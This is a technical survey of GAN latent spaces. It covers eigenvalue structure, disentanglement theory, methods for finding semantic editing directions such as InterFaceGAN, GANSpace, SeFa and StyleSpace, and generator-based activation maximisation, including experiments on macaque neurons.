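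Random directions hide this unevenness because each one mixes all the eigenvectors. Wang and Ponce showed that the variance of squared speed across random directions is only 2/(n+2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 256 that is less than 1%. They think StyleGAN2's penalty doesn't even out the eigenvalues because random probes already produce nearly equal lengths, which leaves little to penalise. *JIVE* (2026) reports a similarly rapid decay in newer generators distilled to work in fewer steps, and random changes to their inputs generally don't meaningfully alter the final image.

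Wang and Ponce tested whether directions that change the image strongly at one code also do so at another. They took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how fast the image changes along them at a second code, and correlated the results with the second code's own eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in the W space of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and roughly 0.6 to 0.7 in the Z space of those two models. On a linear scale, which gives the largest eigenvalues more weight, BigGAN's correlation drops to 0.658. Strong directions thus tend to remain strong, and in the two StyleGAN models more so in W than in Z, which helps explain why adding one fixed vector to many different codes can work.

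As a control, Wang and Ponce randomly rearranged the weights within each layer. In the trained BigGAN, later layers also strongly amplified the directions that the first layers amplified most, but in the scrambled generators they did not. Most scrambled generators also had more even eigenvalues. Training therefore aligns the layers. The control gave a less clear result on whether directions agree across the space, because some scrambled generators kept strong correlations and others fell close to zero. They attribute this mixed result to their statistic, which also depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are.

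Whether people can recognise the changes is a separate question, which Wang and Ponce put to 185 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw five images, each changed along the same direction, from one of four generators:

| | Ten strongest directions | Random directions outside the top 15 | Ten weakest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
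| Consistency across images (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing it (1 to 9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The strongest directions had this effect with steps 5 to 10 times smaller. But they scored only 0.3 points higher on consistency than random directions, and people found them no easier to describe. The study is good evidence that strong directions change the image efficiently, but only modest evidence that they correspond to attributes people can name.

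Better support comes from a comparison with another team's work, which had searched BigGAN for interpretable directions with a different method and sorted the results by eye. All but one of the directions that team kept lay more than 95% within the space of the ten strongest eigenvectors, while the ones it rejected averaged about 10%. Since the weakest directions change almost nothing in the image, adding them to a meaningful direction doesn't alter its effect. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to whether they make the same edit.

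### Training, depth or data

Wang and Ponce suggest two possible causes for the unevenness, one of which is training by gradient descent. Earlier theory showed that in deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps, gradient descent aligns the layers so that the direction one layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. That theory concerned classifiers, and Wang and Ponce left open whether it applies to generators.

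Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, found that depth alone can make a Jacobian's singular values uneven. They studied products of random matrices in which some units are randomly switched off, a simplified model of a network's Jacobian before training. After L layers, the i-th largest singular value is roughly e^{γ_i L}, where γ_i decreases with i, so the ratios between singular values grow exponentially with depth. With wide layers and no units switched off, their formula implies that the ratio of the largest singular value to the middle one grows by a factor of about √2 per layer, reaching about 500 after 18 layers. Squaring this ratio to compare it with eigenvalues of H gives about 260,000, which is already within the range that Wang and Ponce measured.

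This rough estimate leaves out normalisation and ignores that StyleGAN feeds the code in at every layer. Most generators with scrambled weights had more even eigenvalues than trained ones, so depth probably accounts for part of the unevenness and training for more. Haas and colleagues also proved that sufficiently uneven singular values make the layers' strongest directions align, but they do not combine the two results into a theorem about training, and their experiments used simplified networks.

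Alignment between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers may not be a general feature of trained networks, either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined larger networks, including a Transformer, and found a little alignment soon after training began. This alignment later became more diffuse and showed no clear trend across models.

The other cause Wang and Ponce propose is the data. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, and some of those ways, such as turning a head, change many pixels at once. A generator that reproduces the data would have to give these changes the strongest directions. They cite three face generators (Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2) whose strongest directions all include head direction, sex and age. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural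 networks* (2025) also reports a finding by Choi and colleagues that the codes locally occupy fewer dimensions as they pass through StyleGAN's mapping network, with the fewest in W.

The training data is the more convincing explanation for why directions carry meaning. Depth and gradient training can explain why some directions are much stronger than others, but a deep network with random weights also has strong directions, and its images are meaningless patterns. Only the data can explain why the strong directions turn heads or age faces. The evidence is still thin because all three generators learned from similar portraits. A stronger test would be to train one architecture on portraits that all face the camera and check whether any of the strongest directions still turn the head.

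### Why built-in assumptions are necessary

Even if the data supply the meaning, no training method can recover the separate attributes from images alone without assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a generator G uses three Gaussian numbers, with age depending only on the first and head pose only on the second. Now insert a step that rotates the first two numbers by an angle equal to the third, in radians:

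$$f(z)=(z_1\cos z_3-z_2\sin z_3,\;\; z_1\sin z_3+z_2\cos z_3,\;\; z_3)$$

Suppose that in a generator G, z₁ controls the age of a face and z₂ controls the position of the head, and that f rotates the pair (z₁, z₂) by the angle z₃. Rotating two independent standard Gaussian numbers leaves their distribution unchanged, so f(z) has the same distribution as z. G(f(z)) therefore produces the same images as G(z), equally often, and no discriminator can tell the two generators apart. But in G(f(z)), raising z₁ makes the face older when z₃ is 0 and moves the head when z₃ is about 1.57, a quarter turn. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any distribution of two or more independent numbers, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one.

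They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods meant to produce disentangled codes. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. All of these models were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into codes and reconstruct them, so the experiments don't directly show how GANs behave. The theorem does apply to a GAN's Z, but it is compatible with StyleGAN's results because a generator's architecture is an assumption, and Karras and colleagues conjecture that their synthesis network favours separated attributes.

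More recently, researchers have looked for sufficient assumptions. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement through the singular values and directions of the generator's Jacobian, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions on its derivatives. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that it is enough to have independent codes and a Jacobian with perpendicular columns, so that each number in the code changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others. The second condition excludes the example above. If the columns of G's Jacobian are perpendicular and of length 1, inserting f gives the columns for z₁ and z₃ a dot product of −z₂, which is almost never zero. A more flexible encoder should have made a VAE's codes more independent, but in an experiment the VAE lost its tendency towards perpendicular columns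 and became less disentangled.

StyleGAN2's penalty also pushes the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular, but it acts in W, where nothing makes the numbers in a code independent. When all the singular values are equal, rotating the whole space keeps the columns perpendicular, so the meaningful directions need not line up with individual numbers in the code.

Retraining a generator can change the coordinates too. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) considers two models that produce the same distribution of images from different latent spaces. Distances and angles agree between the two when measured with a metric tensor like Wang and Ponce's, which follows the path through the images. Straight-line distances between codes do not agree unless the generator has no curvature. The proof assumes that different codes always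 give different images and that no direction leaves the image unchanged, and the weakest directions in real GANs come close to violating this. A direction from one generator therefore has no set meaning in another, even if both learned from the same photographs, so researchers have to search for meaningful directions in each generator separately.

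## How are meaningful directions found?

A latent code has hundreds of dimensions, and none has a predefined meaning. Some researchers label generated pictures and look for the direction that best separates the labels. Others look for the directions that change the generator's output most, then ask people to describe the changes. A third group adjusts single channels inside the generator, where attributes tend to be better separated than in the latent code.

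### Learning a direction from labelled pictures

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, a method for attributes with two sides, such as smiling and not smiling. They applied it to head pose, smile, age, gender and glasses in four steps:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes, generate the faces and score each one with a separate classifier trained to recognise the attribute.
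2. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The classifier makes more mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones.
3. With 70% of the kept codes, fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary (a hyperplane) that best separates the two groups.
4. Take the normal n, the vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, as the semantic direction.

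An edit then adds a multiple of n to the code:

$$z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n$$

Moving along the normal n is the shortest way for a code z to cross the boundary, and n·z is the code's signed distance from the boundary. If the boundary separates young faces from old ones, for example, adding αn to z makes the face older when α is positive and younger when α is negative.

On the remaining 30% of the kept codes, the boundaries for Progressive GAN, which takes in the code only at its first layer, were between 95.6% (glasses) and 100% (pose) accurate. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy fell to between 75.3% (age) and 90.3% (pose). Those faces include the ambiguous ones, so mistakes by the scoring classifier account for some of the drop.

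For a random Gaussian code z, n·z follows a standard Gaussian distribution and almost never exceeds 5. When Shen and colleagues moved codes more than 5 from the boundary, the faces no longer looked like the same person. The generator was trained on almost no such codes, so a large α can change much more than the chosen attribute.

### Removing a correlated attribute

The directions for some attributes overlap. In Progressive GAN, the cosine of the angle between two directions was 0.38 for age and glasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and glasses, where 0 is a right angle. The pose and smile directions were nearly at right angles to all the others. The classifier's scores for the generated faces had similar correlations. Shen and colleagues attribute the overlap to the training photographs, in which old people and men wear glasses more often.

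Their remedy, conditional manipulation, subtracts from one direction n₁ its component along another direction n₂:

$$n_1'=n_1-(n_1^{\top}n_2)\,n_2$$

Suppose that the latent space has two dimensions, the glasses direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so the component of the age direction along the glasses direction is 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0). Subtracting this from the age direction leaves (0, 0.6). A step along (0, 0.6) doesn't change the first coordinate, so the glasses score stays the same.

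The correction makes the edit weaker. Rescaled to length 1, the new direction is (0, 1), and a step of the same length along it raises the age score only 0.6 times as much as before. With the measured cosine of 0.38, the factor would be √(1 − 0.38²) ≈ 0.92, a small loss. If the two directions were almost parallel, the edit would barely change the age score.

Projection also requires the overlap between two attributes to appear in the angle between their directions. It does in Progressive GAN and in StyleGAN's Z, and the correction let Shen and colleagues age a face without adding glasses. The correction failed in StyleGAN's W, where the age direction added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract. Without any correction, W still gave better edits than Z, especially over long distances.

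### Finding directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find only attributes for which someone has a classifier. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, dropped the labels and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For StyleGAN they drew a million random codes, ran them through the mapping network and applied PCA to the resulting points in W. With the components as columns of a matrix V, an edit is

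$$w'=w+Vx$$

where each number in x works like a slider, initially set to zero.

BigGAN has no W, and its random codes vary equally in every direction, so PCA on the codes would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues applied it to the activations of the first linear layer instead. They then used linear regression to find the latent direction u_k that matches the k-th component, where x_j^k is the coordinate of sample j along that component:

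$$u_k=\arg\min_u\sum_j\left\|u\,x_j^k-z_j\right\|^2$$

In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 principal components accounted for 85% of the variance. Across all the generators, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint and shape. Some components changed several attributes at once. The second component for faces, for example, turned the head and changed gender, but applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with little other change.

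Härkönen and colleagues kept a cat's first eight coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. As a control, they fixed eight random directions instead, which had no such effect. They also compared GANSpace's edits with InterFaceGAN's by eye, and GANSpace's looked similar but slightly more entangled.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got better edits from independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. But Härkönen and colleagues had measured the principal coordinates of W and found them almost independent. Independence therefore isn't enough to separate attributes, because two coordinates can vary independently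 while each changes several attributes.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, presented SeFa, which needs no samples at all. The first step of a generator is usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant, y = Az + b. Moving the code by αn therefore changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that change y most:

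$$n^*=\arg\max_{n^{\top}n=1}\|An\|_2^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer can find in under a second. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into styles, and one can stack the matrices of several layers to study them together.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on faces. In 59% of the comparisons, people thought SeFa changed the intended attribute better. Shen and Zhou also asked ten annotators about the 50 strongest directions for the bottom two layers of five generators. Only 9 to 15 of the 50 produced an obvious change, and the annotators found nearly all of those meaningful.

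Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained a second network, the reconstructor, to tell directions apart. They drew a code z, picked a column k of a matrix A at random and shifted z by a random amount ε along that column. The reconstructor received the pictures before and after the shift and had to output k and ε. Training adjusted both the reconstructor and A to minimise

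$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{cl}(k,\hat k)+\lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\right]$$

where the hats mark the reconstructor's guesses, L_cl penalises a wrong column, L_r a wrong amount, and λ is 0.25. The columns of A thus move towards changes that are easy to distinguish. Without the second term, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which is easy to recognise and useless as an edit.

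Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged whether each direction acted consistently and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. The shares of directions that met both conditions were:

| Generator and training images | Random directions | Single numbers of the code | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Norm GAN, handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
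| Spectral Norm GAN, anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Progressive GAN, celebrity faces | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 19% | 66% | 69% |

The method helped a great deal on digits and anime faces but barely beat random directions on celebrity faces. In BigGAN, the individual numbers in the latent code were nearly as interpretable as the learned directions, probably because different parts of the code feed different layers. The method was more useful in BigGAN for finding particular directions, such as one that turns the background white without changing the object.

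### Why these methods largely agree

GANSpace and SeFa look very different, but on a linear first layer they give the same answer. Let n_k be an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue s_k², and let the codes be standard Gaussian. The k-th principal component of y is then An_k/s_k, and the coordinate of a sample along it is

$$x_k=s_k\,n_k^{\top}z$$

Regressing z on x_k gives

$$u_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_k z]}{\mathbb{E}[x_k^2]}=\frac{s_k\,n_k}{s_k^2}=\frac{n_k}{s_k}$$

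which is SeFa's direction with a different length. In BigGAN's first layer, a million samples therefore recover almost exactly what the weights already contain. In StyleGAN the methods can differ, because GANSpace measures how widely the mapping network spreads the codes and SeFa measures how strongly the next matrix amplifies them.

The agreement should extend beyond the first layer to the final image, since Wang and Ponce found with their metric tensor that BigGAN's later layers strongly amplify the same directions. The reconstructor also favors directions that change the image, because it cannot identify one that leaves the image unchanged.

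But the prediction applies only to the strong directions as a set. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors changes the image about as much, and these methods don't single out the mixture that a person would name. The methods can therefore find the same ten-dimensional space of strong directions and still produce different sliders.

Methods that favor strong directions can miss small features such as glasses. Shen and Zhou found no separate glasses direction with SeFa in Progressive GAN, and they explain that glasses are too small a variation to score highly. The best match for glasses was the gender direction. Missing small features is a serious drawback for explaining a classifier, which may depend heavily on a feature that changes few pixels.

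### Single channels

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) looked for attributes in StyleSpace, or S, a latent space of StyleGAN2. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, S has 9,088 numbers, of which 6,048 act on feature maps. The other 3,040 act on the steps that convert the maps to colours, and none of them had a localised effect.

They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the latent numbers. Disentanglement is high if each number matters for at most one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. The maximum is 1:

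| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S contain nearly the same information, but S separates it better. Wu and colleagues explain that each number in W affects all the channels of a layer, while each number in S scales only one.

One way to find useful channels is to compute which pixels respond to each channel and compare them with a segmentation map, which marks regions such as the hair and mouth. In one study, a channel counted as locally active if it mostly affected the same region across 1,000 images. This held for 1,871 of the 6,048 channels in the face generator, 913 of 5,952 for cars and 421 of 5,376 for bedrooms. Ears alone had separate channels for visibility, shape and the presence of an earring.

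The other way starts from example pictures with the attribute, such as grey hair. For each channel u, one calculates how many standard deviations each example lies from the average of all generated images, and then

$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

where μ_u^e is the mean of those differences and σ_u^e their standard deviation. A channel that is about 3 above average in every grey-haired face, with a spread of 0.5, scores 6. A channel that is 1 above average with a spread of 2 scores 0.5, because its shift is small and unreliable. With 1,000 examples each, the method found at least one single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes. For three attributes they also tried smaller sets, and 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, provided that they searched only channels active in the relevant region.

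To compare methods, Wu and colleagues moved faces along each control until the target attribute's logit had changed by a set amount, then measured how much the other attributes' logits had changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels changed the other attributes less than GANSpace's or InterFaceGAN's directions did. But the classifiers that produce these logits also entangle attributes. The lipstick classifier could score a man with strong lipstick as wearing none, so Wu and colleagues measured changes in the logits instead of their sign. InterFaceGAN's directions can reflect the same errors, since they come from a classifier's labels.

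AttFind, the part of StylEx that looks for the channels that affect a particular classifier, also searches StyleSpace.

### Switching units off and on

A direction or channel can change an attribute without showing where in the generator the attribute is produced. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated where attributes are produced in Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. They studied channels of the generator, not of a classifier.

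They first looked for units whose activity coincides with an object. They enlarged each unit's activation map r_u to the size of the picture, marked the places where it exceeded a threshold t, and compared them with the region s_c that a segmentation network assigned to object class c. The score is the area the two share, divided by the area that either covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

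One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for matching tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints. In a living-room generator, units matching whole objects were common in layers 4 to 7 and almost absent from the first layer. Units in layers 10 and above mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

A unit can coincide with trees without producing them, so Bau and colleagues then intervened. They set a group of units U to zero, which gave an image x_a, and to a high value typical of the object, which gave x_i. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds:

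$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where P ranges over locations in the picture. Objects tend to depend on several units, and trying every combination would take too long. They therefore gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the strengths by gradient descent to increase the effect while using as few units as possible.

Bau and colleagues switched off groups of 20 units in a 512-unit layer of a GAN that generates conference rooms. Depending on the group, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They think the difference reflects the training data, since conference rooms almost always have chairs. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each wall, but never in the sky or on trees. Later layers must be able to cancel the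 change, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how.

The same kind of intervention can repair a generator. Switching off 20 units that were most active in visibly flawed pictures lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

### Attributes that stay together

When two attributes often occur together in the training photographs, every method has trouble separating them. Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 generated faces along InterFaceGAN's original directions and rescored them. The glasses direction raised the gender score by 0.37 and the glasses score by only 0.24. The age direction raised the age score by 0.50 and the gender score by 0.35. GANSpace's edits had similar side effects. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

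StyleSpace doesn't fully avoid this problem. For 10 of their 26 attributes, including "young", Wu and colleagues found no single channel that gave clean control. They found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which all correlate with age in the photographs, and concluded that changing apparent age takes several channels. This may be the right result, because people also judge age from a combination of signs.

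A direction that changes several attributes at once makes a classifier's behavior harder to explain. If moving a face along an age direction also adds glasses, and the classifier's output then changes, the experiment does not show whether the wrinkles or the glasses caused the change. Separate channels for each attribute make it possible to change one at a time.

A direction can also act differently on different images. GANSpace's wrinkle edit aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face, and its makeup edits had little or no effect on male faces. In BigGAN, one direction made pictures bluer, which could look like winter in some classes and night in others. If a classifier's output stays the same when a man's face is moved along the makeup direction, the classifier may still depend on makeup, because the picture may not have changed. Researchers therefore need to check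 that the edit worked on each image before drawing a conclusion from the classifier's output.

### Giving directions names

Except in supervised methods, people name the directions after finding them, and the names depend on which pictures they look at. Bau and colleagues collected 5 to 9 descriptions for each of 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. People who saw the 20 images that activated one unit most strongly called it "sofa", while an automatic method that used 1,000 images labelled it "ceiling".

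In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues tried to build a shared vocabulary from such descriptions. They used a BigGAN trained on scenes and generated 1,280 directions, each chosen to change one layer's activations as little as possible, so that the edits would be more specific than random ones. They applied each direction to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and an outdoor market, and people on Mechanical Turk described the 5,120 changes in their own words. After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms. Only 1,372 of these occurred more than once, and 122 occurred in all four kinds of scene.

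Most descriptions named several changes at once, such as snow, dark clouds and cold. To obtain one direction per word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They then solved a regression:

$$E=(W^{\top}W+\lambda I)^{-1}W^{\top}D$$

Each row of D is a direction that people described, W records which words occur in each description, and each row of E is the direction for one word. The constant λ keeps these word directions from growing too long. Schwettmann and colleagues call the assumption a simplification, since "red" means something different for hair than for brick. They report that the word directions also work in other scenes and can be combined.

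They also compared their unprocessed directions with GANSpace's and with random ones, collecting 6,000 descriptions for each kind. People used 3,156 distinct words to describe their directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for random ones. A second measure scored how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same change were. Their directions scored 0.393, random directions 0.375 and GANSpace's 0.343. These differences are small, but people agreed more about random directions than about GANSpace's principal components.

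### Recent uses

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) surveys ways to train generators on few images and includes GANSpace as a way to get more varied pictures from these generators. He and Gori (2026) compare two sets of images, much as Wu and colleagues compare examples with the average. The 2025 study of iris images uses a gradient-guided search, which needs neither names nor a direction that works for every image.

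## How can a generator show what a unit responds to?

Semantic directions describe the generator itself, whereas activation maximisation uses the generator to study another network. It searches for the generated image that makes a chosen unit in that network, such as CaffeNet's output for "candle", respond most strongly.

A simpler approach is to run many photographs through the classifier and keep those with the highest activations. Nguyen and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The collection may contain nothing close to what the unit responds to, and a photograph doesn't show which of its features matters. If a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may respond to the mower, the grass or both. If an image generated from scratch to activate the unit also contains grass, that is better evidence that the unit responds to grass.

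### Searching over pixels

In its original form, activation maximisation changes the pixels directly. With a(x) for the unit's activation on image x and η for the step size, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The unit's activation rises, but the resulting image usually looks like noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that the gradient often has large high-frequency components (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), while natural images consist mostly of gradual changes.

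An image has to change very little to raise a unit's response. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 196,608 numbers in an image of 256 by 256 pixels, where each number lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by 196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 20. A person would hardly see these changes, but they add up in the unit's sum, so a search over pixels can raise the response without drawing an object.

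### A generator that inverts a classifier

The 2016 method by Nguyen and colleagues searches over the input of a generator instead. They used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to invert CaffeNet. In that training, a photograph goes through the first layers of CaffeNet, and the resulting activations serve as the code from which the generator G has to rebuild the photograph. Three losses push it to do so:

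1. The rebuilt image must be close to the original pixel by pixel.
2. The two images must produce similar activations in a fixed classifier.
3. A discriminator must be unable to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

Only the last of these is the adversarial loss of a GAN. The codes come from photographs rather than from a fixed random distribution, so there is no standard way to draw a random code and get a typical picture. The generator can therefore rebuild a wide range of images, but it doesn't learn which codes are likely.

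To find a picture for unit h of the network Φ, one searches for the code

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\big(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\big)$$

with λ = 0.005. The penalty is mild: a code of length 100 costs half a unit of activation, while a good photograph of a goldfish gives CaffeNet's goldfish output an activation of about 40. The clipping keeps each number in the code between 0 and 3σ, where σ is its standard deviation over validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because these layers never output negative activations.

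Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that invert different layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave coherent objects. The best images came from fc6, the first fully connected layer, whose code has 4,096 numbers. They suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small patch, so the search adjusts the patches without any information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four. A fully connected layer draws on the whole image, and its code can determine such features for all the pixels together.

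They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so the score the search maximises cannot be used to separate good explanations from bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues chose λ, the number of steps and the learning rate by trying random settings and keeping those with the best-looking images. This is reasonable if the aim is a readable picture, but it also favours settings that produce what people expect to see.

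### When the studied network differs from the inverted one

The generator learned to invert CaffeNet, and its pictures are best for CaffeNet. It also worked well for a network of nearly the same design trained on 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of places, which suggests that the subject of the training photographs matters little. The images were less sharp for a heavily modified version of CaffeNet trained to recognise human actions in video. Quality was also lower for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and lower still for a ResNet with 50 layers, although both learned from the same photographs as CaffeNet.

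Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatch in design caused the decline or whether gradients propagate less well through deeper networks. Either way, a blurred picture from a ResNet is no evidence that the ResNet learned blurred features, and the method can't fairly compare networks of different designs. One could train a new generator for each network, but that takes a lot of computation. Fitting a linear map from the network's activations to the W space of an existing StyleGAN takes less.

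### The unit's contribution and the generator's

The generator was trained on more than a million photographs, so it might produce a clean image of a candle regardless of what the "candle" unit had learned. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by training three networks with CaffeNet's architecture on 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 were ordinary ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained altered photographs, which were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. They then visualised the output units of all three networks with the same generator.

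Images generated for units trained on ordinary photographs often showed coherent objects in natural colours, while those for units trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details. The generator had not been trained on altered photographs, so these distortions must have come from the units.

The test shows that the search can make the generator produce images unlike its usual output when the unit has learned something unusual. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary classes, because the generator and the classifier learned those from the same photographs. A picture with natural colours would look the same whether the unit's response depended on those colours or the generator supplied them by default. The evidence is also limited because all three networks shared CaffeNet's design, for which the method works best, and the comparison was by eye.

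Nguyen and colleagues also tested why some units gave pictures that lacked structure, such as patches of fur instead of a whole dog. They took five such classes, moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into separate new classes, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The units for the new classes gave whole objects, including a school bus with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cats had shown such a view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings (a kind of finch), whose units had given whole objects from the start. The pictures therefore lacked structure because of what the units had learned.

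The most convincing use of the method includes a check on real data. Researchers generated a whole video for units of an action-recognition network, and the frames didn't connect smoothly. This suggested that the network was ignoring the order of events. They confirmed it without a generator by shuffling the frames of real videos, which hardly changed the network's decisions.

### One picture or many

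CaffeNet's unit for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, led the 2016 method to much the same picture from every starting point: a close-up of a single plant against green. Real photographs of cardoons vary far more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, explained why by treating the search as drawing samples from a probability distribution. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid y=c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

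where p(x) is the probability that x occurs as a natural image and p(y = c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c. A step that samples from this distribution in the space of codes has three parts:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\epsilon_1\big(R(h_t)-h_t\big)+\epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial\log p(y=c\mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}+\text{noise}$$

R is a network trained to remove noise from codes, so the first part, R(h) − h, points towards more typical codes. The second part raises the classifier's confidence, and the noise keeps the search moving among different pictures. Plain pixel search has only the second part, which is why it finds unrecognisable images. The earlier generator method replaced the first part with a pull towards the zero code and had no noise, so it settled at one local maximum.

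A separate network trained to clean up codes worked poorly as R, because it modelled the codes badly and the images barely improved. Using the generator and CaffeNet together as R worked better, with the generator turning the code into an image and CaffeNet turning that image back into a code. The best variant produced varied and often nearly photographic images at 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

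Although the earlier pictures lacked variety, they closely resembled the nine real photographs that activated the cardoon unit most, so they showed fairly well what activates the unit most strongly. They poorly represented the full set of pictures that the classifier accepts as cardoons.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient search needs access to the network's weights, which nobody has for a brain. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm and used it on neurons in macaque monkeys. They called the method XDream. It uses the same kind of generator, with codes of 4,096 numbers, and runs as follows:

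1. Start with 40 codes whose images are random grey textures.
2. Show each image to the monkey for 100 milliseconds, with a blank screen of 100 to 200 milliseconds in between, and count the neuron's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears.
3. Keep the 10 codes with the highest counts and make 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes of the current generation, favouring those with high counts.
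4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

They ran 46 experiments in six monkeys on sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to objects or faces. The response to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. The average rise per animal was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. The strongest responses to generated and reference pictures differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the generated picture gave the stronger response in 24 of those.

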